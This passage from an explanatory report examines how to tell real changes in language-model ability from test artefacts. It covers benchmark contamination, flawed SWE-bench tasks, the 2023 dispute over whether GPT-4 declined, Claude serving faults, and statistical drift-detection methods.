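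Ideally, the two models would be identical except for their cutoffs. Arunkumar and colleagues came close with versions of one small model trained on text up to 2011, 2015, 2019 and 2024, and with versions of a second model. They gave each version the date of a quarter and asked whether US economic growth had been above or below 2%. But only 16 to 20 questions fell between consecutive cutoffs, and the intervals for the differences in AUROC were 0.61 to 1.08 wide. Intervals this wide are nearly useless, because AUROC runs only from 0 to 1.

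Model versions that could not have known most of the answers still reached an AUROC of up to 0.64, because their guesses for certain eras happened to fit the outcomes. A score above 0.5 is therefore not evidence of memory. The fair baseline is the score on the same questions of a model that can't know the answers.

Another approach compares each original question with a reworded version instead of relying on dates. Xiao and Cheng tested this approach on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After a correction for changes in difficulty, those models scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording, while models trained only on legitimate material showed no advantage. The rankings of 47 public models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, were almost identical on the original and reworded questions, so contamination had done little to change their order. The method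 does not detect contamination in a model trained on the reworded versions.

### Human solve rates as a second control

People who enter a contest haven't seen its questions before, so their results can show whether later questions are harder. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) uses contestants' results to compare models' scores on the AIME of 2024 and 2025. For example, if a student needed 60% of the marks to reach the top tenth in 2024 and 55% in 2025, a model that scored 60% on the 2024 questions should score about 55% on the 2025 questions. Many models did 10 to 20% better on the 2024 questions than this comparison predicts, and QwQ-Preview did nearly 60% better. The 2024 questions had been online for longer, and *MathArena* concludes that most leading models were contaminated with them.

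Each year's test has only 30 problems. For a model that scores around 80%, the difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 10 points, so a 10-point excess in one model is weak evidence. Agreement between models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all answered the same 60 problems. QwQ-Preview's result is stronger evidence because it stands out from the results of other models that took the same tests.

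Each model answered each of the 30 problems four times, and Balunovic and colleagues treat all 120 answers as independent in their confidence intervals. For a score of 87.5%, this gives a standard error of 3 points. If a model's four answers to a problem always agreed, the correct standard error would be 6 points.

Comparing a model's solve rates between contests requires accounting for how hard each contest was. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) sorts the problems in each programming contest into easy, middle and hard thirds by how many teams solved them. This doesn't adjust for differences in difficulty between contests, because even a very hard contest has an easiest third. The paper also ranks each model among the human teams, which does adjust for difficulty if the teams are equally good each year.

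Questions can also become harder for machines but not for people. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) found that three leading models' ratings dropped sharply on recent contests, while people seldom have drops of that size. One possible reason is that organisers had begun to choose problems that models handle badly, to make cheating harder. If so, comparing the models with people would make the drop look like the result of memorisation. An older model tested on the same contests would be a better control, because such problems should lower its score too.

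Human results are least useful for judging whether difficulty changed when people do little better than chance. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 however hard the questions are, so the score of a forecaster who does only slightly better will hardly change with difficulty. In the forecasting study, human forecasters scored 0.232 on the questions before the cutoffs and 0.243 on those after, so the small difference is weak evidence that difficulty barely changed.

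### SWE-bench Verified: memorised fixes and faulty tests

A test set from a single period can't be split at the cutoffs of newer models, because all its questions were written before those cutoffs. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real faults in 12 open-source software projects. A model gets a description of the fault and the code from before the repair. It succeeds if its changed code passes hidden tests, which mostly come from the original repair. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By 2026, the training data of any leading model could include all the tasks and their solutions.

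The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each task.

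| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Tests demand a particular implementation that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check for functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. OpenAI reviewed only tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. A model without inside knowledge that solved all the others would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% leaves little room for improvement.

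A model can get that inside knowledge from exposure to the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the parameter appeared in a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, with up to 15 turns for each model. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or exact wording from the tasks. These examples show that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks or their solutions, but not how many points the exposure added to their scores.

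Unfair tests lower a capable model's score, but memorised details help a model pass them. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, but it would be wrong to subtract these from GPT-5.2's score, because it might have solved the same tasks under fair tests. The two faults distort comparisons between models more, because a model with more exposure to the tasks scores higher than an equally capable model with less.

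*BenchChecker* (2026) estimated the effect by removing contaminated tasks, which lowered the ten leading scores by up to 11.8% of their original value. On Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark, the largest drop was 55.9%. Removing tasks can also change the mix of difficulty, but this is unlikely to fully explain the drops, because scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by more than 20% even among tasks rated at one to four hours of work.

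OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), it withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after an audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has since reviewed all 731 public tasks and repaired the faults it found. Scores on the original and repaired versions aren't comparable, because an unchanged model can score higher when the tests no longer reject correct work.

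## Hosted language models: has the service changed, or only the test?

Most people use a language model hosted by its developer or another company. The provider can change the model, or the software around it, without changing the name. To detect such changes, a tester can send the same questions on different dates. The questions can't have become harder, although a newer version may have memorised them. A drop in the score may still come from a quirk of the test rather than a worse model.

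### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

OpenAI offered dated copies, or snapshots, of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave both snapshots of each model the same tasks. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's score on judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% with the March snapshot to 2.4% with the June one. Articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought this result to a wide audience.

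Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on such a test, and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, although neither can recognise a prime. The table compares GPT-4's scores, in per cent, with those of these two rules and one other simple rule.

| | 500 primes | 500 primes and 500 composites |
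| --- | --- | --- |
| Always "prime" | 100 | 50 |
| Always "composite" | 0 | 50 |
| "Composite" if the last digit is even or 5, otherwise "prime" | 100 | 84 |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4 | 51.1 |

Narayanan and Kapoor tested the snapshots on 500 composite numbers. GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June, and GPT-3.5 did the reverse. They concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and that only their default answer had changed.

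Chen and colleagues added 500 composites in a revision that October. GPT-4's accuracy still fell by 33 percentage points on the balanced set, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, but the two teams chose their composites differently. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, of which 67% end in an even digit or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded numbers with a factor below 30, so the last digit never showed that a number was composite.

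GPT-4 got 70% of the random composites right in March, and its total score was almost exactly what the last-digit rule would give. The March score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could test a number for larger divisors. Still, the June version did worse on the balanced set because it called nearly every number composite.

### Behaviour and capability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Developers build most capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which they rarely repeat. They regularly adjust behaviour with cheaper fine-tuning, which can make a model stop showing an ability it still has.

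Another of Chen and colleagues' tasks illustrates the difference better than the primes do. A number is "happy" if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, over and over, eventually gives 1. GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in short intervals. These are its scores in per cent:

| Prompt | March | June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without a request for steps | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Asks for step-by-step reasoning | 83.6 | 35.2 |

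The June version did worse than the March version only when the prompt included an instruction to work in steps, because the June version didn't follow that instruction. Its answers averaged 10 characters, compared with 2,164 in March. About a third of the intervals contained exactly one happy number, so a model that always answered "one" would have scored nearly as well as the June version.

This suggests a change in behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the June version still has the ability. To check, a tester would have to find a prompt that makes that version write out its steps, then see whether the score recovers.

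The programming test raised the same issue. Chen and colleagues asked for solutions to 50 easy LeetCode problems and told the models to return only code. LeetCode accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March and 10% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the June version had merely added text around the code, which made the answers fail even if the code was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text for their revision, GPT-4's score instead rose from 52% to 70%. With only 50 problems, part of that rise could be luck, but there is no sign that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

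A change in formatting can also make a model seem to improve. In a test where GPT-4 answered questions through a separate program, its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% later. The program sometimes could not read the March answers, even when they were correct.

The revision also added a test of whether GPT-4 follows simple instructions. For one instruction, to answer yes or no in square brackets, its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version did use the brackets, but it failed because it wrote "Yes" with a capital letter, which the example prompt doesn't forbid. This result has the same weakness as the original programming test.

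The change harmed users. A company that fed GPT-4's answers directly into other software could find that most of its programs no longer ran. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and say it is little comfort to users that the ability still exists if they need new prompts to use it. Developers could keep using the March snapshot, but OpenAI maintained snapshots for only a few months. Willison (2023), a software developer, doubted that GPT-4 had got worse and thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

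### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problems to three faults in the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting sometimes made very unlikely words probable. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code.
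- In late August, an update exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. Claude Haiku 3.5, and possibly two other models, sometimes lost the most probable next word from the list of candidates.

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change to how the servers divided their work then made it worse, and the fault affected 16% of these requests in the worst hour of 31 August.

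Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting. The company says that the evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

An average can easily hide such a fault. Suppose Claude answers 80% of test questions correctly on a normal server and 40% on a wrong one.

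| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Drop in average score | Questions needed before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8% | 0.32 points | about 245,000 |
| 16% | 6.4 points | about 600 |

The last column is for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with different questions in each run. If the tester's requests never go to the wrong servers, asking more questions will not reveal the fault.

Users could notice more because the harm fell repeatedly on the same people. After one request went to a wrong server, the follow-up requests usually went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some of them had severe problems while others saw nothing unusual, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

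Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the faulty updates and replaced the approximate method of choosing candidate words with an exact one. It also promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the servers that customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints. Its checks before each update now look for unexpected characters. Detecting a fault this way takes far fewer cases than detecting it from an average score, because a model that is working properly almost never produces such characters. If one answer in 1,000 contains stray Thai characters, testing 3,000 answers gives a 95% chance of catching at least one.

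### The same model in a changed product

Claude Code's quality declined again in the spring of 2026, although the models available through Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' software, were unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the product. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Later that month, a faulty change meant to save computing costs made Claude keep losing its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. In April, Anthropic added an instruction for Claude to keep its answers short, which made its code worse.

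A tester who sent fixed questions through the API would have found no change and might have dismissed the complaints. The test has to run on the product people use, with its default settings and hidden instructions. In this case, it also needed long sessions with a pause in the middle, because the second fault appeared only in those.

Anthropic had tested the April instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed the instructions one line at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and the worst result from a large set of evaluations tends to overstate the true drop.

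According to InfoQ (2026), one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. This matches the reported symptoms, and Anthropic's account supports some of her claims. But real sessions don't repeat the same tasks, so a change in what people asked for could explain part of the shift.

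### Asking the same questions many times

A controlled test keeps the prompts, settings and scoring the same and changes only the model or the date. It also needs several attempts at each problem, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, two attempts will have different outcomes 48% of the time even though nothing has changed. With 50 attempts on each date, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

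Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between the March and June snapshots. When they ran the same snapshot twice, only 2.8% of the answers changed for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the difference wasn't due to chance.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, made a much larger comparison of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, and compared the success rates question by question. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions tested. The table shows the results for the move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

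| Questions | Change in average, points | Improved | Got worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 on specialist knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 100 on olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 300 on following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

To see how many changes chance would produce, Xu and Wu pooled both models' answers to each question, divided them at random into two groups and repeated the analysis. They did this 1,000 times, and at least 95% of the repetitions showed no changed questions. The changes in the table are therefore real for these questions. A company that depends on the knowledge questions that got worse would gain little from the higher average.

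The shares may be lower on other tests, because Xu and Wu chose test sets with many questions that the models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They rejected several popular benchmarks that had too few such questions.

It is also less certain that GPT-5.6 Sol is worse at olympiad mathematics in general. Of the 24 problems on which its results changed, it did worse on 15 and better on 9, and a split at least that uneven happens about 31% of the time by chance. Asking each problem another 50 times wouldn't help much. The tester would need more problems, just as testing the advertising models required more days.

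Xu and Wu scored the same answers to the instruction test in two ways. The strict score fell by 3.9 points, but a looser score that ignores small differences in format fell by only 0.04, so nearly all of the loss was in exact formatting. Reporting both scores would have avoided much of the 2023 dispute, because the strict score is the relevant one for users whose software needs an exact format, while people who read the answers may prefer the looser one.

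Formatting doesn't explain the mathematics result, because the scoring program almost never failed to find an answer. Xu and Wu set all three models to "medium" reasoning effort, but that setting may not produce the same amount of reasoning in each. A lower score could therefore come from less ability or just less reasoning, and repeating the test at several effort levels would help separate the two.

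Small changes in how a test is run from day to day can also look like a change in the model. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots rate the same items twice a day. For presidential actions, ratings from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than two sets from the same day. But both runs on a given day used the same random order of items, and the order changed each day, so it may explain some or all of the extra difference. Using a different order for each run on the same day would show how much.

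### Comparing two sets of answers

Questions with right answers cover only part of what people ask. A more general method tests whether answers collected on two dates come from the same distribution, meaning that the service was equally likely to give any particular answer on both dates. It needs no answer key, so users can apply it to their own prompts.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token (a word or part of a word). They then calculate

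distance = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

where S is the average similarity between two answers drawn from the sets in brackets. If nothing has changed, old and new answers resemble each other as much as they resemble their own set, and the distance is close to zero.

For one-word answers, similarity is 1 if the words match and 0 if they don't. Suppose a service that answers only "yes" or "no" used to say "yes" 80% of the time and now says it 60% of the time. Two old answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two new ones with probability 0.52, and an old and a new one with probability 0.56. The distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

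To find out whether chance could explain this distance, the tester shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculates the distance each time. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the P value is about 0.012.

In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published models.

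A different distribution doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, and the distance was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on programming tasks. A provider that made every answer more polite could fail the test without making the model less capable. The test can also miss changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power stayed below 20% in experiments with quantised versions of smaller models, and that it could raise a false alarm when two providers ran the same model with different software.

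### Checking every day

Regular monitoring has to be cheap. Some services return the next token along with the probabilities of the most likely candidates, on a logarithmic scale. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token and compare the average log probabilities from two periods. They estimate that hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. For services that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that searches for prompts whose answers shift noticeably after even a tiny change to the model.

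Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services every hour, for a combined 42.8 years of monitoring. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose parameters are public. No provider confirmed what had changed, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in how the service splits text into tokens.

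No changes were found in OpenAI's 19 services, but the observations cover only 6.9 service-years in total. If each service changed at random an average of 0.43 times a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no changes in that time.

Hourly test requests also tend to miss rare faults. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, as in August 2025, there is an 82% chance that none of a day's 24 test requests will be affected.

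Frequent checks need a stricter threshold for the same reason that comparisons between many cohorts do. A daily test at the 5% level raises about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Chauvin and colleagues would have run roughly 375,000 hourly tests, which would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms at that level. They therefore counted a change only when the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This keeps false alarms rare but probably misses small changes.

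A cheaper precaution for a single service is to check each alarm by repeating the test on new answers. If the daily test uses the 5% level and the repeat uses 0.1%, the chance of a confirmed false alarm over a year is less than 2%. The tester can then run the paired questions, with strict and loose scoring and more than one prompt, to find out whether the service has become less able or only answers differently.
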